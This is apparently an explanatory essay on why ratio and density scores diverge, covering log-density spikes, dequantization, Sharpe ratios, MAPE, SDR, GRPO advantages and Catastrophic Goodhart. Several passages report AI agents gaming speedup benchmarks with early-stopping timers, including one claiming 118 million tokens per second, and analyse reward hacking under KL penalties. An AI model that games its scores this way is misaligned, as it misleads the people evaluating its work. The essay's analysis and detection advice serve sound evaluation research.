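The value of a density depends on the unit of measurement. Switching a temperature forecast from Celsius to Fahrenheit divides every density by 1.8 and lowers every log density by 0.59. Switching from metres to millimetres lowers every log density by 6.9. The shift is the same for every forecaster, so the gap between two of them does not change. But a log density of zero has no special meaning, and neither does a claim that one model's log density is 10 per cent better than another's. The meaning of a fixed limit on width also depends on the unit, since a minimum width of 0.001 is one metre for data in kilometres and one micrometre for data in millimetres.

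Many measured quantities fall on round values, and testing a forecast on fresh data does not reveal that it has a spike at one of them, because new outcomes land on the same values. Suppose one worker in ten reports earning exactly 20 dollars an hour, and a smooth forecast has a density of 0.05 per dollar at that point. A second forecast scales the smooth one down by a tenth and puts the freed probability in an interval a millionth of a dollar wide around 20. Its average log score is higher by about 1.36 nats per worker, and each further tenfold narrowing adds 0.23. Predicting that many workers will report 20 takes real skill, but the size of the gain depends on the width of the interval, which contains no information about wages.

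The true distribution in this example has no density because it puts positive probability on a single number. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) warn in *ScoringBench* that the log score is strictly proper only among distributions that have a density. The 2005 forecasting contest that encouraged artificial spikes shows how easily organizers can overlook this condition. Quiñonero Candela, Rasmussen and colleagues (2006) explain in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge* that they had set up the contest to reward good probabilistic predictions as well as good point predictions.

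Replacing the logarithm with a square does not remove the problem if the score still uses the density. Izbicki and Rodrigues (2026), in *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression*, compare models mainly on a penalty of the form

∫ f(z)² dz − 2 f(y)

where f is the forecast density and y the outcome. A forecast spread evenly over an interval of width w that contains the outcome gets −1/w, so this penalty falls without limit too, and faster than log loss. On 39 datasets, general-purpose pretrained models usually won. Two of the exceptions had outcomes that take few distinct values or nearly so. A small network that sorts outcomes into bins beat the pretrained model TabPFN-2.5 on a dataset called Digits by putting its probability exactly on the possible values. That lead vanished when the training set grew from 50 examples to 500, but a similar one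 on a dataset called BlackFriday persisted at 20,000. Izbicki and Rodrigues see a structural weakness of the pretrained model there. Since the penalty rewards narrow bins as well as accurate probabilities, bin width may account for part of the gap.

*ScoringBench*, which covers 101 datasets, guards against this. Landsgesell and colleagues drop datasets whose target has only a few distinct values. Before computing any score that uses densities, they smooth out lumps of probability and sort the forecast into bins of equal width, so that no density can exceed one divided by that width.

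### Digital images

Images are an extreme case of round numbers, because a digital pixel usually takes one of 256 whole values. A model that treats pixels as continuous can put a narrow spike on each whole number. Every tenfold narrowing then adds 2.3 nats per pixel, or about 1,800 nats for a small image of 28 by 28 pixels. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) notes that this can produce arbitrarily high likelihoods even on test images, and recommends dequantization, a remedy that was then becoming standard. The evaluator adds a random amount u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, to each pixel before scoring.

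The noise works because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. For an image x and a model density p,

average of ln p(x + u) ≤ ln ∫ p(x + u) du = ln P(x) ≤ 0

The integral is the total probability P(x) that the model assigns to the unit cell belonging to that image. The score is therefore at most the log of an ordinary probability. If a model concentrates its density in a small part of the cell, most of the noisy copies fall outside that part and score very badly. The score reaches its upper bound only when the density is flat across the cell. *Flow++* (2019) uses this argument to show that training on the noisy data cannot make a model collapse onto the discrete values. It also uses a second network to learn the noise distribution, because a smooth model has difficulty representing a density that is flat across each cell.

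The evaluator must also track units. Dividing pixel values by 256, so that they run from 0 to 1, multiplies the density by 256 for each pixel and raises the log score by 8 bits per pixel. *Zero-Variance Gradients for Variational Autoencoders* (2025) corrects for this with a constant of log 256 per pixel. Without the correction, a model scored on the 0-to-1 scale would look better by about 4,350 nats per 28-by-28-pixel image.

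Dequantization remains standard, but it fits some newer models badly. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) notes that diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, train on data blurred with bell-shaped noise, while evaluators test them on data with uniform noise added. The mismatch lowers their measured likelihood.

### Deep models and thin surfaces

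The collapse of the two-component mixture carries over to neural networks. A deep latent-variable model, such as a variational autoencoder (VAE), draws a few hidden numbers at random, and a network turns them into the mean and covariance of a bell curve over the data. Mattei and Frellsen (2018), in *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models*, prove that the likelihood of such models has no upper limit, even for a network with a single hidden unit. They choose weights that fix the mean at one training example. As they increase one parameter, the variance approaches 1 for hidden numbers on one side of a dividing plane and 0 for those on the other. The result is in effect a mixture of a broad curve and a spike, both centred on that example.

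Such a model generates data in a single round cluster around that example. Mattei and Frellsen connect this to mode collapse, in which a generator produces too little variety, and infer that unregularized training is likely to move toward these solutions, although the theorem proves only that they exist. Mattei and Frellsen also prove that a minimum variance ξ in every direction caps the log-likelihood at −½ ln(2πξ) per dimension of each data point, which is about 1.38 nats when ξ is 0.01. Models that output probabilities for black-or-white pixels need no such limit, because their log-likelihood cannot exceed zero.

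A more serious problem arises when real data fill only a small part of the space of possible values. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and many researchers accept the manifold hypothesis, that images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Because such a surface has no volume, a density can be enormous everywhere on it and still integrate to one. *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2022) proves that maximum likelihood therefore depends very little on how probability is distributed over the surface. For any smooth distribution on the surface, right or wrong, there is a sequence of densities that approaches that distribution while growing to infinity at every point of the surface.

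The simplest example from Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues has data at only two values, −1 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. If a model has equally narrow spikes at both values but the wrong weights, 0.8 and 0.2, its average log score is 0.58 nats lower than it would be with the right weights. Narrowing the spikes by a factor of 1.8 makes up the difference. A VAE they trained on such data produced both values but gave 1 a probability of only 0.53.

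Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When Scores Learn Geometry*, show how the terms compare in general. If the data lie on a d-dimensional surface in D dimensions, and we blur them with bell-shaped noise of width σ, the log density at a point near the surface is approximately

−r²/2σ² + ln q − ((D − d)/2) ln(2πσ²) + a curvature term

where r is the point's distance from the surface and q is the density along the surface at the nearest point. Only ln q depends on how the data are distributed along the surface, and it does not grow as σ shrinks. The third term adds 2.3 nats per missing dimension for every tenfold narrowing. For images of 784 pixels on a 20-dimensional surface, narrowing by just 1 per cent gains 7.7 nats. Li and colleagues conclude that a model has to find the surface before it can learn anything about the distribution on it, and that the second task demands far greater accuracy.

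A model whose density spikes on the surface containing the training data also gives test data very high likelihood, because they lie on the same surface. The failure therefore doesn't produce the gap between training and test likelihood that reveals ordinary overfitting, and more data do not fix it. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues propose first compressing the data to a few dimensions and then fitting a density to the compressed data, which no longer have the extra dimensions that allow the spike. They prove that this recovers the true distribution if the compression loses no information and the density model is flexible enough.

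The paper tested the method with FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, for which lower is better. On handwritten digits, a VAE scored 197, and adding a second density model on its compressed data lowered this to 70. A larger VAE trained with added noise scored 186, so noise alone did not help there. Noise did help a model that generates pixels one after another, lowering its FID from 99 to 35, compared with 72 for the matching two-step model. The case for compression over noise is therefore stronger for VAEs than in general, and the paper marks some of its FID scores as unreliable.

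The same singularity appears in *Probability flow ODEs in score-based and reflected diffusion models* (2026), which studies a deterministic way of running a diffusion model, where each point moves from noise toward the data at a computed velocity. For data on a sphere, the velocity at points off the surface grows like 1/t as the remaining time t goes to zero. Individual paths can still reach the data, but the flow squeezes a whole volume onto a surface, so it cannot be run backwards in the usual sense.

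*From Core to Detail* (2026) defends adding noise when training normalizing flows, which are models that reshape a simple distribution through reversible steps. Fresh Gaussian noise is added to every example at every training step. This thickens the surface the data lie on and stops the model from reaching unlimited likelihood by memorizing the finite training set. With the paper's noise width of 0.05, no model can average more than about 1.58 nats of log-likelihood per dimension on the noisy data. However, the model can't learn any structure finer than the noise.

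## Why ratio metrics diverge

A density is probability divided by width, so the spikes in density forecasts are one case of a general problem with ratios. Take a score a/b in which both numbers are positive. Adding a small amount δ to a raises the score by δ/b, while subtracting δ from b raises it by about aδ/b². The second gain is about a/b times the first, and a/b is the score itself. Subtracting δ from b therefore raises the score about twice as much as adding δ to a when the score is 2, and about 500 times as much when the score is 500. If both changes take the same effort, an optimizer with a score above 1 gains more by shrinking b, and the advantage grows with the score.

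Measurement error behaves the same way. An error of fixed size ε in b changes the score by about aε/b², so halving b quadruples that change. This would not happen if the error shrank in proportion to b, but a clock that is off by five microseconds is off by that much however short the interval it times.

### Speedup and a clock that stops early

Speedup is the old running time divided by the new one, so it diverges as the measured new time approaches zero. Suppose a job takes 10 milliseconds. Cutting that to 5 gives a speedup of 2. But if the job runs on a graphics processor, the main program can continue while the processor computes. A timer that stops when the processor accepts the work, instead of when the results are ready, might record 0.02 milliseconds. The reported speedup would then be 500, even though the job still takes 10 milliseconds.

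| Clock reading (ms) | Speedup | Range if the clock is off by up to 0.005 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.998 to 2.002 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 19.8 to 20.2 |
| 0.02 | 500 | 400 to 667 |
| 0.005 | 2,000 | 1,000 to infinity |

A real improvement of 5 milliseconds added 1 to the score, but cutting the hand-off from 0.02 to 0.01 milliseconds would add 500. Anyone who wanted only a higher score would therefore do better to shorten the hand-off than to speed up the job itself. AI agents have exploited speedup scores in much this way.

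### Percentage error when demand is zero

Mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE, averages the size of each error relative to the true value:

MAPE = (100/n) Σ |y − f| / |y|

where y is the true value, f the forecast and n the number of forecasts. It is infinite if any y is zero and the forecast is not, and 0/0 if both are zero. Zeros are ordinary in sales data, since many products sell nothing in most weeks.

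A forecaster can lower the expected MAPE by forecasting closer to the outcomes where the denominator is small, even though customers' demand sets the denominator. Suppose a shop sells 10 units on nine days out of ten and 1 unit on the tenth, and the forecaster cannot tell in advance which day is which. Forecasting 10 every day gives a MAPE of 90 per cent, and forecasting 1 every day gives 81 per cent. The second forecast scores better although it is wrong on nine days out of ten, and a manager who stocked 1 unit a day would run out on those nine days.

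One popular variant divides by the average of the forecast and the true value. When the true value is zero, every positive forecast scores 200 per cent, whether it was 0.01 or 10,000. Another approach divides each error by the error of a naive forecast, which repeats the last observation. This means dividing by zero whenever two consecutive observations are equal.

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, tried the standard measures on three real series: one from a well-known forecasting competition, Disney's monthly stock returns, and sales of a lubricant. Only their own proposal gave usable values for all three. It is the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE:

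MASE = (average |y − f|) / (average change between consecutive observations in the past data)

where the changes count as positive whichever way they go. If past weekly sales were 0, 2, 0, 0, 3 and 0, the average change is 2, so a forecast of 1 in a week with no sales has a scaled error of 0.5. Its percentage error is infinite.

MASE diverges only if every past observation is the same, but it can still be very large when they are nearly the same. If sales changed once, by one unit, in the last 100 steps, the denominator is 0.01, and a forecast that misses by one unit has a scaled error of 100. A few nearly flat series can therefore still dominate an average over many products.

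### The Sharpe ratio

Investors often rank funds by the Sharpe ratio, which William Sharpe introduced in 1966:

Sharpe ratio = average excess return / standard deviation of excess returns

The Sharpe ratio divides a fund's average excess return (its return above the interest on a safe asset) by the standard deviation of that excess return. The ratio goes to infinity as positive excess returns become constant, because the standard deviation approaches zero. Unusually good years also increase the standard deviation, so a manager can improve the ratio by giving up the best returns.

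*Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) describes an imaginary analyst who knows which half of the firms in each industry will do better over the coming year. On American shares from 1981 to 1999, buying that half and betting against the other would have earned about 64 per cent a year in a typical industry, with no losing years. The Sharpe ratio of this impossible strategy, spread equally over the industries, is only 4.26, because the size of the gains varied. If the analyst could throw away everything above the worst year's return, the returns would no longer vary and the ratio would be infinite.

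Managers without foresight can achieve an infinite measured Sharpe ratio by selling insurance against rare disasters. Suppose a fund collects 0.3 per cent of its capital each month and loses 9.7 per cent in a crash, which has a 1 per cent chance in any month. Ignoring interest, its true monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.2. But there is a 79 per cent chance of no crash in the first two years, in which case the fund reports 24 identical gains and an infinite ratio. *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* (Rácz, 2019) describes a version with a single option, a contract that pays the buyer if a price moves far enough. Since the measured ratio is infinite with positive probability, its expected value is infinite too.

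The true ratio has a ceiling. Goetzmann and colleagues show that, in a market where investors can bet on every outcome, the largest possible Sharpe ratio S satisfies

S² = Σ q²/p − 1

where p is the actual probability of each outcome and q the probability implied by market prices. In the insurance example, prices imply a 3 per cent chance of a crash, and the formula gives 0.2, which the fund already achieves. So the infinity comes entirely from estimating the ratio on too little data.

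The same paper describes a Dallas hedge fund, Integral Investment Management, that claimed to have the highest Sharpe ratio in its industry in 1998. Its high ratio appears to have come partly from selling insurance of this kind on American share indices. The Art Institute of Chicago, one of its investors, lost nearly $43 million.

Managers can also change the denominator over time. One who holds assets that rarely trade can report a gain of 4 per cent and a loss of 2 per cent as two gains of 1 per cent, which keeps the average the same but removes the variation. After a lucky start, a manager can move everything into safe assets and keep the good ratio. Goetzmann and colleagues find that the best response to a bad start is to borrow and take more risk. Such behaviour harms investors even when managers report returns honestly. *Implications of Sharpe Ratio as a Performance Measure in Multi-Period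 Settings* (Cvitanić, Lazrak and Wang, 2007) shows that managers who maximize the ratio over a short horizon hurt clients with a longer one, and that the harm is significant even if the client's horizon is only slightly longer.

In 2007 the four economists who wrote *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* proposed a replacement, in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*. It has no standard deviation underneath:

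Θ = 1/((1 − ρ)Δt) × ln[ (1/T) Σ ((1 + r)/(1 + r_f))^(1 − ρ) ]

In this formula, r is the fund's return in each of T periods, r_f is the safe return, Δt is the length of a period in years, and ρ, usually between 2 and 4, sets how heavily losses count. The result is how far above r_f a guaranteed return would have to be for an investor to find it as good as the fund's record. With ρ = 3, the insurance fund scores 3.6 per cent a year if no crash comes in two years and minus 2.2 per cent if one does. Its true value is 2.2 per cent, so a lucky record still overstates it, but only by a limited amount.

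The manipulation-proof performance measure is somewhat easier to manipulate than its name suggests. Smoothing returns can raise the score, although Rácz writes that it cannot. With ρ = 3, reporting two gains of 1 per cent instead of a gain of 4 per cent and a loss of 2 per cent raises it from 0.86 to 1.00 per cent per period. The Sharpe ratio rewards the same smoothing far more, rising from 0.33 to infinity. The measure also does not penalize the risk of disaster very heavily. In the base case of Maillard's *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* (2017), where monthly volatility is 6 per cent, one unit of skewness toward losses adds only about 3 per cent to the penalty for risk.

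Correcting the performance measure doesn't stop managers from gaming the pay scheme based on it. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* proves that managers with no skill can game any scheme that rewards superior performance, even one that delays bonuses or fines managers for poor results.

An extremely high ratio can at least serve as a warning. Rácz describes a "doubt ratio", roughly twice the average excess return divided by its variance, plus one. Among 1,710 hedge funds, Brown and colleagues found 34 with doubt ratios significantly above 150, and other statistical tests also flagged 27 of those.

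### Signal-to-distortion ratio

Engineers who train systems to separate overlapping voices compare each output ŝ with the clean recording s:

SDR = 10 log₁₀( ‖s‖² / ‖ŝ − s‖² )

The double bars stand for the total size of a signal, so the ratio compares the energy of the voice with the energy of the error. SDR is measured in decibels, and ten decibels mean a factor of ten. It goes to plus infinity when the output is perfect and to minus infinity when the clean recording is silent but the output is not. If both are silent, it is undefined. Silence is common in recordings of meetings because most people are listening most of the time.

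The standard training loss averages the SDR over the outputs. *SA-SDR* (von Neumann, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2021) shows that this favors improving the voice that is already better separated. The slope of the loss for each output is proportional to 1/‖ŝ − s‖. If two equally loud voices have SDRs of 30 and 10 decibels, the error in the first is ten times smaller in amplitude, so its slope is ten times steeper. One perfect output makes the average infinite even if the other is unintelligible.

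The thresholded version adds a fraction τ of the voice's own energy to the error:

thresholded SDR = 10 log₁₀( ‖s‖² / (‖ŝ − s‖² + τ‖s‖²) )

With τ = 0.001, a perfect output scores 30 decibels. An output with a true SDR of 30 scores 27, and one at 10 scores 9.96, so the threshold barely affects the scores of poor outputs. *Unsupervised Sound Separation Using Mixture Invariant Training* (2020) uses it to stop well-separated examples from dominating training. The threshold doesn't help with silent targets, because τ‖s‖² is zero when s is zero. Adding a small constant to the numerator as well avoids the singularity at silence, but *Real-time Speech Enhancement and Separation with a Unified Deep Neural Network* (2023) warns that this biases training toward silent targets, which are easy to learn.

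Von Neumann and colleagues instead add up the energies of all the voices and all the errors before dividing. The resulting SDR diverges only if every voice is silent or every output is perfect. On simulated meetings, a speech recognizer got 13.5 per cent of words wrong when training used the averaged SDR, 13.6 with the averaged thresholded version, 12.5 with the summed version and 12.2 with summing and thresholding together. Part of the gain comes from extra data, because the averaged SDR and its thresholded version cannot use single-speaker segments, which make up about half of the total. An averaged loss that can use them reached 12.8. Late in training, the averaged losses often became unstable, but the summed ones never did.

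The error in the denominator also depends on what counts as an error. A widely used toolkit filtered the clean recording to match the output before comparing them, so it did not count any distortion that a short filter could reproduce as error. In *SDR*, Le Roux, Wisdom and colleagues (2018) trained a filter to destroy speech, and it removed most of the frequencies. The toolkit gave the result 11.6 decibels, while a stricter version of the ratio, which allows only a change of volume, gave −4.7. Plain SDR can also be exploited, though less. If a voice and the noise over it are equally strong and unrelated, halving the volume of the whole recording raises the ratio from 0 to 3 decibels, though the voice is no clearer.

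### Division inside a training algorithm

A vanishing denominator can also sit inside the optimizer. Group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a common method for training language models to reason. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer receives a reward R. The algorithm then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

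Suppose seven answers earn 0.800 and the eighth earns 0.801. The standard deviation is 0.00033, and the eighth answer gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it were the only right answer among eight. If the extra 0.001 is grading noise, training reinforces that noise as strongly as it would a lone right answer. When all eight rewards are equal, the advantage is 0/0. Programmers usually add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the advantage zero when the rewards are equal, but a constant of one in a million barely changes the 2.65.

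As a result, questions that the model nearly always gets right, or nearly always gets wrong, receive extra weight, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call "question-level difficulty bias" in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), stops dividing by the standard deviation. It also stops dividing by the length of the answer, which had softened the penalty on long wrong answers. Dr. GRPO kept accuracy about the same and made wrong answers much shorter. One would expect the second change to shorten wrong answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of the standard deviation.

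With right-or-wrong rewards, the distortion is limited because the most uneven split in a group of eight, short of unanimity, is seven to one. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the update by 3.0 for that split and by 2 for an even one, so the lopsided question's relative weight rises by about half. In a group of 64, it could rise by a factor of four. The lone answer in the seven-to-one group does receive a larger advantage than any answer in an evenly split group, but the average size of the eight advantages is only 0.66, compared with 1 for the even split. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, therefore overstates the bias when it suggests that nearly decided questions receive the largest advantages overall.

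The measured effect is modest. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tracked five training runs with groups of eight and found an average multiplier of 2.84 on the hardest questions and 2.43 on easy ones, a gap of 17 per cent. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with a billion parameters solved 52.6 per cent of school arithmetic problems after standard training, and 52.9 and 54.4 per cent in two runs with Dr. GRPO. The two Dr. GRPO runs differ from each other by about as much as from the standard run. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) found a larger effect when training a model to state its confidence accurately. Removing only the division by the standard deviation raised the model's score by 0.06 on average across tasks.

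Another method, DAPO, keeps the division but discards groups whose rewards are all equal. This removes the 0/0, but DAPO would still keep the group whose rewards differ by 0.001. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that for right-or-wrong rewards the three methods amount to different treatments of the group's standard deviation.

### Telling a real gain from a small denominator

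A very large ratio can reflect a real improvement, so a rule that rejects every speedup above 20 can discard valid results. In *InferenceBench*, two standard serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, ran with default settings and handled 49 and 51 times as many requests per second as the baseline when up to 64 requests arrived at once. With one request at a time, they produced the first token only about 1.2 times as fast. That pattern makes sense for software built to process many requests together, and the results were consistent across repeated runs, with standard errors of around 2.

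Repeating a measurement reveals noise in a small denominator, because the ratio varies widely between runs. The noise does harm mainly when people keep only the best of many attempts. For example, if the baseline takes 10 milliseconds, a job that averages 0.02 milliseconds has a speedup of 500, but people will record 667 if its fastest reading is 0.015 milliseconds.

Repeating a measurement does not catch a denominator that someone has shrunk on purpose, because a clock that stops too early does so every time and the scores still agree. A better test is to enlarge the true quantity until the trick can't hide it. For example, the tester can run the 10-millisecond job a thousand times in a row and time it with a separate clock that stops only after the last result arrives. A real fiftyfold speedup finishes in 0.2 seconds, while the job with the faulty timer takes 10 seconds. This test also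 covers unintended exploits, such as when a training algorithm happens to find the volume loophole in SDR.

An investor sees only one history of a fund. With a 1 per cent chance of a crash each month, an investor would have to watch the insurance fund for about 25 years to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one, so it is quicker to look for the risk in what the fund holds.

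## Theory of when selection favours extreme scores

Any chance of an infinite score makes the average score infinite. But an optimizer tries only finitely many outcomes, so it can search for a long time without finding one that has an infinite score. Whether it reaches a singularity depends on how much the score rises there, how rarely the optimizer samples that region, and whether anything it finds along the way leads the search toward it.

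### Four ways of searching

Gradient descent follows the slope of the score at the current position. The slope of log p is 1/p, so an attacker who could change p directly would raise a classifier's loss faster and faster as p approached zero. But most models compute p from unbounded numbers called logits, and as p shrinks, it responds less and less to its logit. These effects cancel, so the slope of −log p with respect to the logit is −(1 − p), which is never steeper than 1. The loss therefore rises by about the same amount at every step and cannot become infinite in a finite number of steps. Similarly, for the spikes in mixture models, the slope of −ln σ is −1/σ, but its slope with respect to ln σ is constant, so an optimizer that adjusts ln σ narrows the spike by the same factor at each step.

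The gradient of a score doesn't help an optimizer find a singularity if the score is flat around it. For instance, no small edit to an honest program brings it slightly closer to stopping its clock early. Reinforcement learning can handle such scores because it samples outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An output with probability p and score M adds about pM to the average update, so one with a probability of one in a billion and a score of a trillion should dominate. But in a run of a million samples, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that it never appears.

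Best-of-n selection draws n outputs from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that the result depends only on how the scores rank the outputs. An infinite score therefore wins no more often than one barely above the best honest score, and only the exploit's probability matters. If that probability is one in a million, 64 draws include the exploit 0.006 per cent of the time, and a million draws include it 63 per cent of the time.

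Evolutionary search makes random changes to its best candidates so far, so its chance of finding an exploit depends on how rare the exploit is among their variants. Suppose an exploit needs three particular changes, each with a chance of one in a thousand. Independent draws would take about a billion attempts, but a search that keeps each change as it appears would take about 3,000. The search can keep them only if each change alone raises the score, or at least doesn't lower it. The size of the score also matters if candidates reproduce in proportion to their scores, because one that scores a million times higher than the rest produces almost the whole next generation.

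An agent that reads the scoring code can notice a division and work out what would make the denominator zero. The chance of an extreme score then depends on how likely the agent is to think of the exploit and use it, rather than on how rare the exploit is among random programs. For example, the *InferenceBench* agent that reported 118 million tokens per second did not have to find its exploit by chance.

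### Catastrophic Goodhart

Developers often train chat models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model, trained on human judgments, scores each response, and training raises that score while penalizing KL divergence from the original model. The penalty is there because the reward model is less reliable on responses unlike those it learned from. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward model's error. It proves that the penalty can fail if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. Some policies (rules for choosing responses) then get an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence and no more true value than the original model.

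A power-law tail shows how this works. Suppose the original policy has an average score of zero and scores above M with probability M^(−a). A new policy does the same as the original most of the time, but in a share e of cases it picks only from the original's responses that score above M. Its average score rises by

gain ≥ eM

Picking only from those responses makes each of them M^a times as likely, which on its own would be a divergence of a log M. Doing it in a share e of cases costs at most that share, because KL divergence is convex:

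KL ≤ e · a · log M

With M at one million, a = 2 and e = 0.001, the gain is at least 1,000 and the KL divergence is at most 0.028 nats (the exact value is about 0.020). The gain grows in proportion to M, but the divergence grows only with the logarithm of M, so cheating less often with more extreme scores achieves the same gain with less divergence.

| Score threshold M | Share of cases e | Gain at least | KL at most (nats) |
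|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 0.028 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 0.00004 |
| 10¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 | 0.00000006 |

If e shrinks only as 1/√M, the gain goes to infinity as M grows, while the divergence still goes to zero. True value hardly changes. If V lies between 0 and 1, a policy that differs from the original in one case in a thousand can change the average of V by at most 0.001. Kwa and colleagues extend the argument to any light-tailed V, and to language models that choose one token at a time. The token case works because the reward depends only on the finished text, and suitable token probabilities can reproduce any distribution over texts.

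The construction fails when the score has an exponential tail. If the original policy scores above M with probability exp(−M), picking only from those responses gives a KL divergence of M nats. Doing so in a share e of cases gives about eM nats and raises the average score by about eM. No other policy does much better. For a score that follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, raising the mean to m requires at least m − 1 − ln m nats. A gain of 1,000 therefore requires 993 nats, and a limit of 0.028 nats allows a gain of only about 0.25. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any light-tailed score, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average score.

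They also prove that light-tailed errors do no lasting harm if they are independent of true value. The best policy under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies each response's original probability by exp(U/β). Since

exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β)

an independent error leaves the distribution of V just as a perfect reward model would. If V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty then raises the average of V without limit.

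The weakness arises because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between each response's new and old probabilities, so a very rare response can become enormously likelier while adding little to the divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends Rényi divergence, which raises that ratio to a power before averaging. The policy with a KL divergence of 0.020 nats has an order-2 Rényi divergence of 13.8 nats. The paper's guarantee covers tails that fall like exp(−t^θ), which can be heavier than exponential but are lighter than a power law. An earlier post by Kwa, *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty* (2024), suggests limiting the ratio itself. If scores start at 1 and originally exceed M with probability M⁻², capping the ratio at 100 keeps the average score from exceeding 20.

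The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues say that training may well find other high-scoring policies instead. The policy with M at one million relies on responses that the original model produces once in a trillion attempts. Reinforcement learning that starts from the original model would probably never sample such a response unless responses with intermediate scores led training toward it.

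### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, because one outlier could indicate a heavy tail.

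Random sampling reveals little about the far tail, since 30,000 draws will usually miss anything much rarer than one in 30,000. The researchers therefore also used gradients to search for texts that Starling would score highly. The best text scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its probability under the chat model was about 10⁻⁵⁸², far too low for sampling to find it. A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a small part of the possible texts, so higher scores may exist.

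A reward model with a limited input length has finitely many possible inputs and therefore a highest score, so it cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call a score heavy-tailed in effect if it follows a heavy-tailed curve up to very large values. The tests also measured the total score U, whereas the theorems about independent error concern the error X. A light-tailed total suggests light-tailed errors, since heavy tails in V and X would otherwise have to cancel.

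### When errors depend on quality

The assumption that errors are independent of quality is harder to defend than the assumption that they are light-tailed. In a 2023 experiment by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, true performance fell as optimization pushed up a reward model's scores. Kwa and colleagues cite this result and suspect that the reward model's errors depended on quality.

The paper also gives an example in which an error that looks harmless breaks the guarantee. Let V be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let the error be normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of V, but very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses, because only those have errors. The paper gives 0 as the limit of the average V as the score threshold rises. The correct limit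 is 1, because responses with V near 1 need a slightly smaller error to reach the threshold, and this advantage grows as the threshold rises. The guarantee still fails, since the average V would rise without limit if the error were normal and independent of V.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the error decides which one applies. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. When the goal and the error are jointly normal with mean zero, the average goal among cases where the metric exceeds a high threshold m is about

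m × (g + c) / (g + s + 2c)

where g is the variance of the goal, s that of the error, and c their covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees that g + c is positive. The goal then keeps rising with the metric, even though the correlation between the two among high scorers falls to zero. They call this the benign case. The assumption matters a great deal. With g = 1, s = 4 and c = −1.5, the factor is −0.25, so selecting for a metric above 100 gives an average goal of about −25. Light tails alone therefore do not make selection safe.

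Their heavy-tailed example links large errors to low values of the goal, and selection drives the goal to zero. Surprisingly, this happens faster when the tail is lighter. With a threshold of 100 and a scale parameter of 1, the average goal is about 10⁻⁴ for a tail parameter of 3 and 10⁻⁸ for a tail parameter of 5, which gives the lighter tail. An error of a given size is rarer under the lighter tail, so in this construction it occurs only at a lower value of the goal. Other kinds of dependence could behave differently.

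### Drawing more samples

The theory for best-of-n selection has the same structure. Gui and colleagues assume that true reward is bounded and that the error is independent of it. As n grows, the true reward of the selected response rises to its maximum if the errors are normal, rises to a plateau if they have exponential tails on both sides (the Laplace distribution), and eventually falls back to the average of a random draw if they are heavy-tailed. But the decline can come too late to matter. In simulations with a very mildly heavy-tailed error (a Student t-distribution with 30 degrees of freedom), true reward was still rising at n = 512. If the error is normal but varies most for the worst responses, selection can do worse than a random choice.

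For questions with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe selection as a race between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of score are normal, and right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

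n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

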